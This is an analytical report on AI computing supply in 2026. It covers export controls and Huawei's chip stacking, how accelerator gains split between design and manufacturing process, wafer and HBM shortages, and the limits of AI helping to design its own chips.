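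| Grinding wafers thin | Limited restrictions |
| Etching through-silicon vias | Partly: Lam Research's tools are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Filling the vias with metal | Yes |

Epoch AI also counts polishing the bonding surface among the mostly uncontrolled steps. It concludes that the controls leave room for two-layer chips but hinder taller stacks, because every middle layer needs vias through its silicon. But two-layer chips also need vias, and Huawei's current phone chip has about 80,000, so its manufacturers already have some way to make them. The controls may make a third layer more expensive or limit how many three-layer chips China can make, but they probably won't prevent China from making them. Epoch AI adds that the controlled tools matter for yield, although its table lists inspection equipment, which finds many of the defects, as uncontrolled.

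Sales figures suggest that Chinese companies are buying bonding machines. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond dies onto wafers, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the last quarter. Besi's sales are an imperfect guide to Huawei's plans, because Huawei bonds whole wafers and the main supplier of machines for that, EV Group, does not publish its finances. China is also developing replacements, and its toolmaker Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

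### Changes in 2026

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its export rules for certain finished AI chips bound for China. It now reviews licence applications for these chips case by case, under strict conditions, instead of presuming that it will refuse them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The change carries out President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee. Other limits remain, and in May BIS reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China still need licences for advanced chips, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026).

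The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would tighten restrictions on exports of chipmaking equipment and its components. The Next Web reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The bill would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match US controls before Washington applied its own rules to any equipment that contains American technology. It would also ban exports of all immersion DUV machines and certain tools for etching at very low temperatures, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Proposes to Tighten China Chip Tool Exports* (2026). By the summer, neither the House nor the Senate had voted on its version.

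The DUV ban would matter most for older nodes. SMIC relies on multipatterning, so it needs more DUV machine time for each wafer than a factory with EUV does. Without new machines, it could expand only as fast as it freed up existing ones or found Chinese replacements. Relaxing the bill's restrictions later would require an act of Congress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, which also reports that three US toolmakers earned $19 billion in China in 2025.

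### Do the controls slow China or speed up its work on stacking?

Supporters of the controls point to Huawei's low output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, with chips three to four years behind. Huawei's newest accelerator also shows the limits it faces, with smaller dies than the last one and a version without HBM. Huawei got some of its earlier parts by evading the rules. In 2024 it bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, which it would hardly have done if SMIC could have supplied them equally well.

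But the controls explain only part of the gap. Intel and Samsung can buy EUV machines and still trail TSMC in density, so SMIC would probably trail with them too. Nvidia also led Huawei in software before the controls existed.

Critics argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, called them a failure in 2025 and said they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Epoch AI thinks the controls have slowed Huawei but accepts part of the argument. A shortage of Nvidia chips pushes Chinese AI companies to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and they find faults that Huawei can then fix. Huawei can get bonding tools relatively easily but can't get EUV machines, which probably also helped persuade it that LogicFolding could work.

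There is less evidence that this has made China's AI hardware better than it would otherwise be. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, years before the controls. AMD and Nvidia are stacking chips without any such pressure, so Huawei would probably have started stacking them eventually.

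The controls have therefore most likely reduced the number and quality of AI chips China can make, and led some Chinese engineers to work on stacking earlier than they otherwise would have. So far the first effect is much larger. The second could grow after 2030 if Huawei can fold large accelerators at a good yield. The January rule somewhat weakens this second effect, because a laboratory that can buy an H200 has less reason to spend months adapting its software to Ascend.

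## How much past progress came from design and how much from smaller transistors

Companies that export controls cut off from newer manufacturing processes can still improve their designs, and how far that can make up for an older process depends partly on where past gains came from. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has attributed only about 13 percent of a thousandfold gain to the manufacturing process. A Princeton study of other specialised chips attributes most of their progress to better silicon, and 92 percent in the case of Bitcoin miners. For AI accelerators, the manufacturing process probably accounts for about a third of the gain, more than Dally's figure, because smaller transistors also made room for the large arithmetic units that he counts as design. The two biggest sources of design gains, shorter numbers and more complex instructions, are nearly used up.

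### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Improvements to a chip multiply. If one change makes a chip twice as fast and another makes it eight times as fast, the total gain is 16. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so each factor's share is

share = log(factor) / log(total gain).

The twofold change is one doubling out of four, or 25 percent of the gain, and the eightfold change is the other 75 percent.

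*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the peak speeds of two Nvidia chips, the K20X of 2012 at 3.94 trillion operations a second and the H100 at 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, at 20,000 trillion. The shares in the table are calculated from Dally's factors.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Share | K20X to B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
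| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Larger die area | not counted | – | 2× | 8% |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× | 100% |

The factor for number formats is plausible. Going from 32 bits to 8 should shrink a multiplier about 16-fold, since its area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Dally's own figures for a 45 nm process show a larger reduction, from 7,700 square micrometres for a 32-bit floating-point multiplier to 282 for an 8-bit integer one.

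Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5. An instruction that multiplies small matrices does 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead. Total energy therefore falls from 21 times the energy of the arithmetic to about 1.3 times, a 16-fold reduction.

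Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The H100 can skip two out of every four weights, but only if developers have set those weights to zero.

### What the split hides

Dally's factors describe peak speed, which is a poor guide to how much faster real work gets. On his chart, the A100 is ten times as fast as the V100, but *Defying Moore* measured a speedup of only 2.1 times when training the language model BERT. Eight-bit numbers and sparsity each double the A100's figure on the chart, and without them its peak is 2.5 times the V100's. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) similarly criticizes "Huang's law", the name for this trend in Nvidia's chips, for covering only five GPUs and mixing different levels of precision.

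By Dally's figures, efficiency rose 1,250-fold from the K20X to the B200. That is a quarter of the gain in speed, so the B200 uses about four times as much power.

Dally's factor of 2.5 for the manufacturing process is the hardest to interpret. He gives no derivation for it, and transistor density rose about tenfold between 28 nm and the 5 nm class. Matrix units contain many multipliers, and a 28 nm die of the same size would fit only about a tenth as many. Crediting the process with the full tenfold increase raises its share of the thousandfold gain to 33 percent and leaves a factor of 100 for everything else.

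Google's first TPU provides a rough check because, like the K20X, it used a 28 nm process. It performed 92 trillion eight-bit operations a second, 23 times the K20X's 32-bit rate, so shorter numbers and matrix hardware could bring large gains without smaller transistors. On a log scale, that 23-fold increase is 46 percent of the gain from the K20X to the H100. Sparsity adds another 10 percent, which leaves at most 44 percent for newer transistors, larger dies and more power. The true figure is probably lower, since the TPU was rated at only 75 watts and a bigger 28 nm chip could have done more.

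### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to separate design from silicon for several kinds of specialised chip. They defined

chip specialisation return = measured gain / gain expected from the silicon.

The estimate of the expected gain uses datasheets for 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs. Curves fitted to this data predict a chip's transistor count from its area and node, and the number of transistors it can use within its power limit. In the resulting model, an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm could have about 1,000 times the throughput of a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm, but a limit of 800 watts reduces this to about 300 times.

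| Chips | Measured gain in speed | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners, per mm² | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video decoders | up to 64× | below 1 for the fastest |
| GPUs running games | 13× to 16× | 1.0× to 1.6× |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on reprogrammable chips | about 24× | up to 6× |

Better silicon improved the Bitcoin miners by a factor of 307, which was 92 percent of their total gain on a log scale. The later video decoders had returns below 1, meaning they used their silicon less well than the earliest decoder did.

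Much of the disagreement with Dally is about how to divide the credit. Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit smaller transistors with all the extra units that fit on a chip, whereas Dally counts much of what Nvidia built with those transistors as better instructions. The tasks also differ. A Bitcoin miner has to calculate a fixed function exactly, so its designers cannot use less precise numbers, but neural networks tolerate rounding, and researchers can change the networks to suit the hardware.

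The measured gain also depends on the starting point. The best Bitcoin chips were about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as an ordinary processor, but only about 600 times as fast as the first custom chips. Switching to custom chips therefore brought roughly a thousandfold gain, and later designs added little beyond the gains from better silicon. Nvidia's gain includes a similar switch, from GPUs built for graphics to matrix processors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the returns from designing chips for neural networks to level off too once the field matured.

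### Recent trends

Progress since then has been fast, though slower than Dally's chart suggests. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated in November 2026) reports that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which would be 110-fold in a decade. It also reports that energy efficiency has improved by roughly 40 percent a year, but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29 percent a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the energy efficiency of whole systems improved by 34 percent a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips.

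Performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

By the same measure of speed, Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as its P100 of 2016, at 5.5 times the price. The P100, made on a 16 nm process, has about 25 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 130 million for Blackwell. This increase in density accounts for a factor of 5.2, or 31 percent of the gain, and using two large dies instead of one accounts for another 13 percent. The remaining factor of about 19 comes from matrix units, clock speed, power and any benefit from short numbers that remains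 after Epoch AI's adjustment. By this estimate too, smaller transistors contributed around a third of the gain, well above Dally's 13 percent.

The direct effect of smaller transistors is lower in the newest generation. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early Rubin systems run DeepSeek R1 with 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200 systems. By TSMC's figures, moving from 5 to 3 nm allows about 1.4 times as much work per watt in the logic, a fifth of that gain. Much of the rest probably comes from faster memory, a new kind of matrix unit and better software.

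Measures that include memory and communication can also show faster progress than peak arithmetic alone. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while eight-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Nvidia's B300 against Huawei's Ascend 950

The same method can split the 6.75-fold gap in four-bit speed between the B300 (13.5 quadrillion operations a second) and the Ascend 950 (2 quadrillion).

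| Factor | B300 relative to Ascend 950 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logic area (about 1,600 against 800 mm²) | 2.0× | 36% |
| Transistor density | about 1.2× | 10% |
| Everything else (circuit design, clock speed, power) | 2.8× | 54% |

Density is the least certain of the known factors. SMIC's N+3 process is rated at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while Blackwell's figure of 130 million comes from a real die. Scaling TSMC's 3 nm rating by the area ratios in *Defying Moore* gives about 143 million for the B300's process, so the true ratio is probably between 1.15 and 1.27. Nvidia moves to 3 nm only with Rubin, so using the 3 nm rating itself would be a mistake, and would raise density's share of the gap from 10 to 36 percent.

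The B200 has as much logic silicon as the B300, on the same class of process, but performs only about 10 quadrillion four-bit operations a second without sparsity. Changes within one generation, including a higher power limit, therefore account for a factor of about 1.35 out of the 2.8.

If Huawei closed all of that remaining gap, the Ascend would reach 5.6 quadrillion operations a second, still less than half the B300's speed. To catch up, Huawei would then need larger dies, but it probably made its dies smaller because large ones have poor yields at SMIC. The manufacturing process therefore matters more than its 10 percent share suggests. If area and density were counted together, manufacturing would account for up to 46 percent. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the B300 is only twice as fast as the faster version of the Ascend, because it has twice the bandwidth.

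### Which design gains can repeat

In Dally's longer comparison, number formats and complex instructions multiplied the speed of Nvidia's chips by 400. The other factors multiplied it by 12 over twelve years, or 23 percent a year, while all the factors together doubled it every year.

Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further" below today's four-bit formats. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these are whole numbers, 1.5 must be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33 percent. Dally proposes spacing the values by a constant ratio instead. With 16 values, each 19 percent larger than the last, the worst error is about 9 percent. Three bits over the same range would raise it to about 17 percent, and two bits to 33 percent. Constant-ratio spacing also turns multiplication into addition, which is easier to compute, but it makes addition harder.

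Another method gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that one unusually large value does not reduce the precision of all the others. A 5 nm test chip that Nvidia built around this idea performed 95.6 trillion four-bit operations per joule, compared with Dally's figure of 9 trillion eight-bit operations for the H100. But the test chip measured only 0.153 mm² and reached that efficiency at its lowest voltage, with half of its input values equal to zero. Designers can gain efficiency by lowering the voltage only if they have transistors to spare. If the test chip ran at 152 MHz at that voltage, the bottom of its frequency range, it would need more than 11 times as much silicon to match its throughput at top speed.

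Developers have not yet taken all the gains that four-bit hardware offers. Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three to four years to spread widely. Nvidia trained a large language model with four-bit numbers on GB200 systems up to 3.2 times as fast as with eight-bit numbers on the same number of older GPUs. This is less than the fivefold difference in peak speed, but still a large gain from chips that companies already own.

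Further gains from complex instructions will be smaller. Nvidia's eight-bit matrix instruction uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic and about 30 for overhead, so removing all the overhead would improve efficiency by at most 19 percent. Sparsity could improve efficiency further if chips skipped three out of four weights, or skipped zeros in the data as well, but only if models stayed accurate enough.

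Nvidia can also keep adding silicon. Peak speed rose 16-fold from the A100 to the B200. Halving the length of the numbers and doubling the die area each contributed a factor of two, which together make up half of the gain on a log scale. TSMC plans to expand packages from 5.5 times the largest printable area in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, according to Epoch AI. Adding silicon makes each accelerator faster, but it lowers the cost of computing much less because buyers pay for the extra silicon and power.

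Moving less data is a more promising way to save energy. According to Dally, fetching a 32-bit word takes 640 picojoules from external memory, 50 from a large memory on the chip and 5 from a small one next to the arithmetic units. Jalapeño's high efficiency comes partly from design choices that reduce data movement. The savings depend on how often a program can reuse its data. Keeping more data on the chip also takes up area, so denser processes help here too.

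Better software can speed up chips after they are sold. Dally reports that better software made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast in training tests over two and a half years. Epoch AI reports that just changing the program that serves a model to users raised one GB300 system's output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per GPU. Huawei may gain more from such work than Nvidia because Huawei's software is less mature.

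Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about ten times as efficient again. On a log scale, that would be about a third of the 1,250-fold gain of the previous twelve years. He also expects a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and more specialised models. Owners of older chips would also get many of the savings from better models, but this would not reduce Nvidia's lead if its customers used the same models.

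## What cheaper design and older nodes can add to the supply of AI computing

A better chip adds to the supply of AI computing only when factories make it and operators put it to work. The supply in any year is therefore the product of three factors:

computing supplied = chips produced × performance per chip × share of that performance used.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 with the combined capacity of 23 million H100s, or an average of 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip. If operators used 40 percent of that peak capacity, the useful supply would be 9.2 million H100-equivalents.

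Faster design brings gains in performance per chip sooner. Cheaper design lets more companies build chips for their own workloads, which can raise both performance and the share of that performance they use. Older nodes add chips, but these perform less well, and Huawei's output shows that they have added little computing power so far. Leading-edge wafers and memory stacks are in short supply in 2026, so cheaper design mostly changes which companies get them.

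### How much faster design could add

Suppose each generation of accelerator is 1.5 times as fast as the last. Performance then grows by a factor of about 1.22 (√1.5) a year if a new generation arrives every 24 months, and by a factor of 1.5 a year if one arrives every 12 months. After six years, accelerators would be 3.4 times as fast on the slower schedule and 11.4 times as fast on the faster one.

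That calculation assumes a generation developed in half the time still brings the full gain. By the previous section's estimates, about a third of past gains came from the manufacturing process, which faster chip design does not speed up. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chairman C.C. Wei said that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching full production now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". Designers working to a shorter deadline may also find fewer improvements. The table shows how these limits would change growth on a 12-month schedule, with shares of the gain measured on a log scale.

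| Assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Every generation still gains 1.5× | 1.50× |
| A third of the gain comes from the process, which keeps its old pace | 1.40× |
| The same, and each generation brings three quarters of the old design gain | 1.31× |
| The same, but each generation brings half of the old design gain | 1.22× |

In the last case the company does twice as many designs and gains nothing.

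Halving the cycle is also hard. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article about investing in AI for chip design, puts the usual cycle at 18 to 24 months and says AI is cutting it to less than a year. But its breakdown of a two-year project suggests a smaller saving. Writing the RTL and checking its function takes 12 to 14 months. If agents halved that work, the cycle would fall to about 17.5 months and performance would grow by a factor of 1.32 a year. To reach 12 months by speeding up that work alone, agents would have to do about 13 months of it in one. Chip companies are also cautious about buying these tools. In a typical trial, a team of fewer than ten people uses four or five licences for a year or more before the company decides whether to expand.

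Shortening design time does not necessarily make launches more frequent, because large companies develop several generations at once and can launch a chip every year even if each takes three years. For them, cutting a year from design brings every launch forward by a year. If performance grows 1.22 times a year, the chips on sale at any moment are 22 percent faster than they would have been, but the growth rate stays the same. Designers who start later also have a better idea of which models the chip will run. 虎嗅网 notes that some chips arrive after the models' needs have changed, so a smaller share of their performance is usable.

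New designs also take time to replace old ones. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expect Blackwell to outsell the newer Rubin in 2026 because Blackwell's supply chain is more mature.

### Cheaper design when wafers and memory are short

Lower design costs should bring more companies into the market. Nvidia charges roughly five times what a Blackwell accelerator costs to make, so competitors have plenty of room to undercut it. If factories had spare capacity, lower prices would let buyers order more chips. In a shortage, competition mainly moves profit from one company to another, because nobody can make more chips. A new design then adds to the supply of computing only if it gets more work out of the same scarce wafers, memory or electricity than the chip it displaces.

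Jalapeño does this with silicon, since by OpenAI's figures its one large compute die does about as much work as the two in an Nvidia GPU. But it needs 3 nm wafers, which are particularly scarce. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that OpenAI wants its own chips to provide 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029. At 700 watts each, that is up to 14 million chips, but the real number would be lower because cooling, networking and other equipment also use some of the power. OpenAI will have to get the wafers and HBM for them from the same suppliers as everyone else.

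The main bottleneck in making AI chips has changed several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies it as packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, especially CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining logic and HBM on an interposer. HBM replaced packaging as the main bottleneck during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. They could still get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers.

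In 2026 the main accelerator families all moved to 3 nm at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues calculate that AI chips, including the processors and network chips around the accelerators, will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output this year and 86 percent in 2027. They consider these wafers the biggest constraint, followed by memory, and say packaging is easing. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* also reports that packaging is easing, with the shortfall in TSMC's CoWoS packaging shrinking from about 20 percent to 10 percent during 2026, but it identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the tightest constraint. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that all three were still in short supply.

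The ranking matters less than it seems to, because the shortages are linked. TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make, and an accelerator is useless without memory, so after one shortage is relieved, another soon limits production. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving a quarter of the smartphone industry's 3 nm wafers to AI would let Nvidia make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or 12 percent of its expected sales in 2026, but only if it could also get enough memory and packaging.

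Electricity was a major constraint in earlier years and still delays some data centres, but evidence from 2026 suggests that chips are now scarcer overall. TSMC told investors in October that demand exceeded supply even after it had allowed for available power and its customers' finances, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. The company had sent a team to the United States to check power supplies and building sites. TSMC benefits when investors believe demand is strong, but it is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 based on that judgement. If electricity became the tighter limit, a chip that does more work per watt would add to the supply of computing even if it used more silicon.

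### How quickly the shortages can ease

TSMC cannot start more 3 nm wafers in its existing cleanrooms because they are full. It made 160,000 to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026) reports that the company's second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and an additional 3 nm factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028. 박 reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, but 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, quotes Wei as saying the same day that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

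Until those factories open, AI companies get more wafers mostly by taking them from other customers, which can't go on for long. Raising AI's share of 3 nm output from 60 to 86 percent gives it 1.43 times as many wafers, but going from 86 to 100 percent would give it only 1.16 times as many. After that, AI's wafer supply can grow only as fast as factory capacity, and TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year. Getting more work from each wafer will then matter more than it does now.

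Higher prices do little to reduce demand. TechNode reports that TSMC planned to raise its 3 nm prices by up to 15 percent in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies make up only 13 to 14 percent of AI chip designers' spending on components, so the increase would add up to about 2 percent to the cost of an accelerator.

Memory is much more expensive. HBM rose from 52 to 63 percent of component spending between early 2024 and late 2025. It takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and nearly four times as much with HBM4, so every extra stack leaves less capacity for phone and server memory. Ordinary memory has become so profitable that manufacturers have less reason to switch to HBM unless buyers pay more. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 and reports that some customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK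 Hynix, a leading HBM maker.

A shortage favours companies that ordered early. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) says Nvidia secured wafers, packaging and memory before others saw the problem, while Google's growth suffered because it was late to secure critical parts. A new company with a cheap, good design is in a worse position than Google, but it has a better chance if its chip avoids the scarce parts. Taalas's chips, for example, need neither HBM nor advanced packaging, so they can add to supply without displacing accelerators that use them, though each chip runs only one model.

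### Spare capacity at older nodes

TSMC says demand for mature nodes is weak outside a few areas such as power management and image sensors. Some of that capacity could make AI chips, but they would add little computing power. In the earlier cost comparison, it took 17 dies at 28 nm to match one at 3 nm. A foundry that switched 100,000 wafers a month at 28 nm to accelerators would therefore add as much arithmetic as 5,900 wafers at 3 nm, or about 3.5 percent of TSMC's monthly 3 nm output. The 28 nm chips would also use about six times as much electricity as 3 nm chips for the same work.

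The 7 nm class is far more useful. Matching one 3 nm die takes 2.1 dies at 7 nm, so 100,000 7 nm wafers would add as much arithmetic as 48,000 at 3 nm, or 28 percent of the monthly output. But these factories are already in use, and 7 nm still accounted for 10 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

For companies with access to leading-edge manufacturing, older factories currently help by increasing the supply of leading-edge chips, so customers don't have to accept a worse chip. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips and using spare capacity on its 7 nm and 5 nm lines to support 3 nm production.

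### Huawei as a test

Huawei shows what a company can do when it can use only older nodes. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 fit the supply formula as follows.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9× |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6× |
| Total peak computing, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26× |

Even at the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei would produce only 6 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The figures also don't account for the share of the chips' performance that is used in practice, which is probably lower for Huawei because its software is less mature.

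More 7 nm-class wafers alone would not fix this, because Huawei runs short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) first. If it had to rely on HBM made in China, its 2026 output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's. Huawei has partly worked around the shortage by matching chips to tasks. The Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of this year's units, processes prompts. That work is limited mainly by arithmetic, so the chip can use slower memory. Huawei keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which generates text.

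Chinese HBM production should grow quickly. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, had capacity for 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei supplied only with Chinese HBM into two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
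| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |

By 2028, most of the remaining improvement in memory supply goes to chips that do too little computing with it. Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents that year, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. The gap in memory bandwidth would be smaller, with Nvidia shipping 32 times as much as Huawei, because bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed.

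Faster or cheaper design would not let Huawei make more chips while memory is the limit. On these numbers, if better designs or more silicon doubled the computing power per gigabyte of memory in 2028, Huawei's output would rise from about 1 percent of Nvidia's to about 2 percent. Adding silicon would take more wafers from SMIC, which could become the next bottleneck. Folded logic, due in Ascend chips around 2030, is one way to use the extra silicon.

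Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei might then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, at least 13 times as many as in 2026. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The forecasts depend on uncertain yields and product plans, but the gap is so large that moderate errors would not close it.

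### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's main system joins 72 GPUs in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, and its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 with 8,192. At peak four-bit speed, the SuperPoD would match about 1,200 Nvidia B300s, or about 17 of Nvidia's racks.

The Ascends would also need much more power. If each draws a kilowatt, as assumed earlier, the chips in the SuperPoD use 8.2 megawatts, while the equivalent B300s use 1.7. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference costs about $14 million over three years, less than a tenth of the Ascends' $164 million price. A data centre with cheap electricity can afford that, but one with a fixed grid connection would get nearly four fifths less computing power from Ascends than from B300s.

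Communication between chips is harder to improve by spending more money. In Nvidia's rack, every GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to any other, even when all the GPUs are sending at once. In the SuperPoD, each chip can put 1,000 gigabytes a second onto the network, but traffic to distant chips shares links. Huawei arranges the chips in groups of 64, joins 16 groups into a pod of 1,024, and joins eight pods together. Programs run well if chips that exchange a lot of data are close to each other.

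Suppose a job on the B300s takes 90 milliseconds to calculate and 10 to communicate. The SuperPoD has the same peak speed, so it also calculates for 90 milliseconds. If splitting the work among nearly seven times as many chips raises communication to 40 milliseconds, the job takes 130 milliseconds, and the SuperPoD does 77 percent as much work in the same time. Huawei would need still more chips to catch up, and those would add more traffic.

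Mixture-of-experts models suit this kind of system. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Operators can spread the experts over many chips so that each chip stores and runs fewer of them. According to Huawei, 96 percent of the resulting messages are two bytes long, so how quickly a chip can send messages matters more than the bandwidth of its links. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the network performs when many distant chips communicate at once.

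Large systems also break down more often. If a chip and its connections fail once in five years on average, a system with 1,200 chips has a failure about every day and a half, and one with 8,192 chips has a failure about every five hours. Each failure can interrupt a training run. Google connects 9,216 of its TPUs in one system, so these problems don't rule out large clusters. But Google starts with faster chips, and Nvidia is enlarging its systems too.

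### AI that helps design its own chips

If AI can design better chips, those chips could supply the computing for better AI, which could then design even better chips. OpenAI calls its version of this idea a "flywheel". The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the programs and algorithms that run on existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, it improves chip designs and manufacturing methods. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help build more factories and chips.

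The loop between computing and chip design speeds up only if each turn produces a larger gain than the last or takes less time. If twice as much computing leads to designs that are only √2 times as good, each turn brings half as many doublings as the one before. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two doublings, and progress stops at four times the starting point. If each turn brings more doublings than the last, growth accelerates until something else limits it. Nobody has measured which case applies to chip design. Shorter numbers and more complex instructions, the two largest sources of past design gains, are nearly used up, which suggests that further gains will be harder to find.

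Time is a firmer limit on the loop, because new chips can't help train or run the next AI designer until they arrive. Overlapping generations can shorten the time between launches, but they don't remove this wait. Jalapeño will first enter service about 13 months after tape-out, and most of its output will come after about two years. The table shows how fast computing power could grow if every turn of the loop brought a 1.5-fold gain.

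| Design time | Next turn starts with first chips | Next turn starts with volume production |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.25× a year | 1.16× a year |
| 3 months | 1.36× a year | 1.20× a year |
| None | 1.45× a year | 1.22× a year |

If the loop has to wait for volume production, even instant design raises growth only from 1.16 to 1.22 times a year. Growth would be faster if each turn of the loop brought larger gains, and a supporter of the argument could argue that much better AI would find designs people have missed. AI could also shorten testing and have the software ready before the chips arrive, but it would still have to wait for the foundry to make them.

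An AI system also gets slower feedback from chip design than from software. According to 虎嗅网, a change that looks good after synthesis may turn out badly after layout, and finding out can take days. Most real designs, and the records of what went wrong with them, belong to chip companies that don't share them. OpenAI's agreement with Synopsys gives it licences for the tools but not those records. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by the team behind AlphaChip, still raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, which reflects investors' expectations rather than results.

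The evidence from 2026 covers only part of one cycle of AI designing the chips it runs on. OpenAI's models helped design Jalapeño, and OpenAI has run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model, on early samples of the chip. No AI system running on Jalapeño is known to have designed a better successor. AI's only measured contribution to the hardware was smaller arithmetic units, which may have freed 4 to 5 percent of the die. A gain of that size every 22 months would add less than 3 percent a year, not counting any time AI saved.

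The software loop is already much quicker than the hardware loop, and engineers can install new kernels on existing chips at once. Jalapeño's AI-written kernels sped up parts of one model by up to 1.8-fold, which is comparable to the gain from the hardware generation in the examples above. Better kernels let programs use more of a chip's available performance, so the gains stop once programs use all of it. Better algorithms can go further by needing fewer operations for the same result.

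For now, the chip-production loop works mainly through money. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026, largely because of its coding agent, and would have added more if it had had more computing. Such revenue pays for chips, and chip orders give TSMC a reason to build factories. AI may eventually help to build them faster, but the loop is slow today because TSMC takes five to seven years for a new process.

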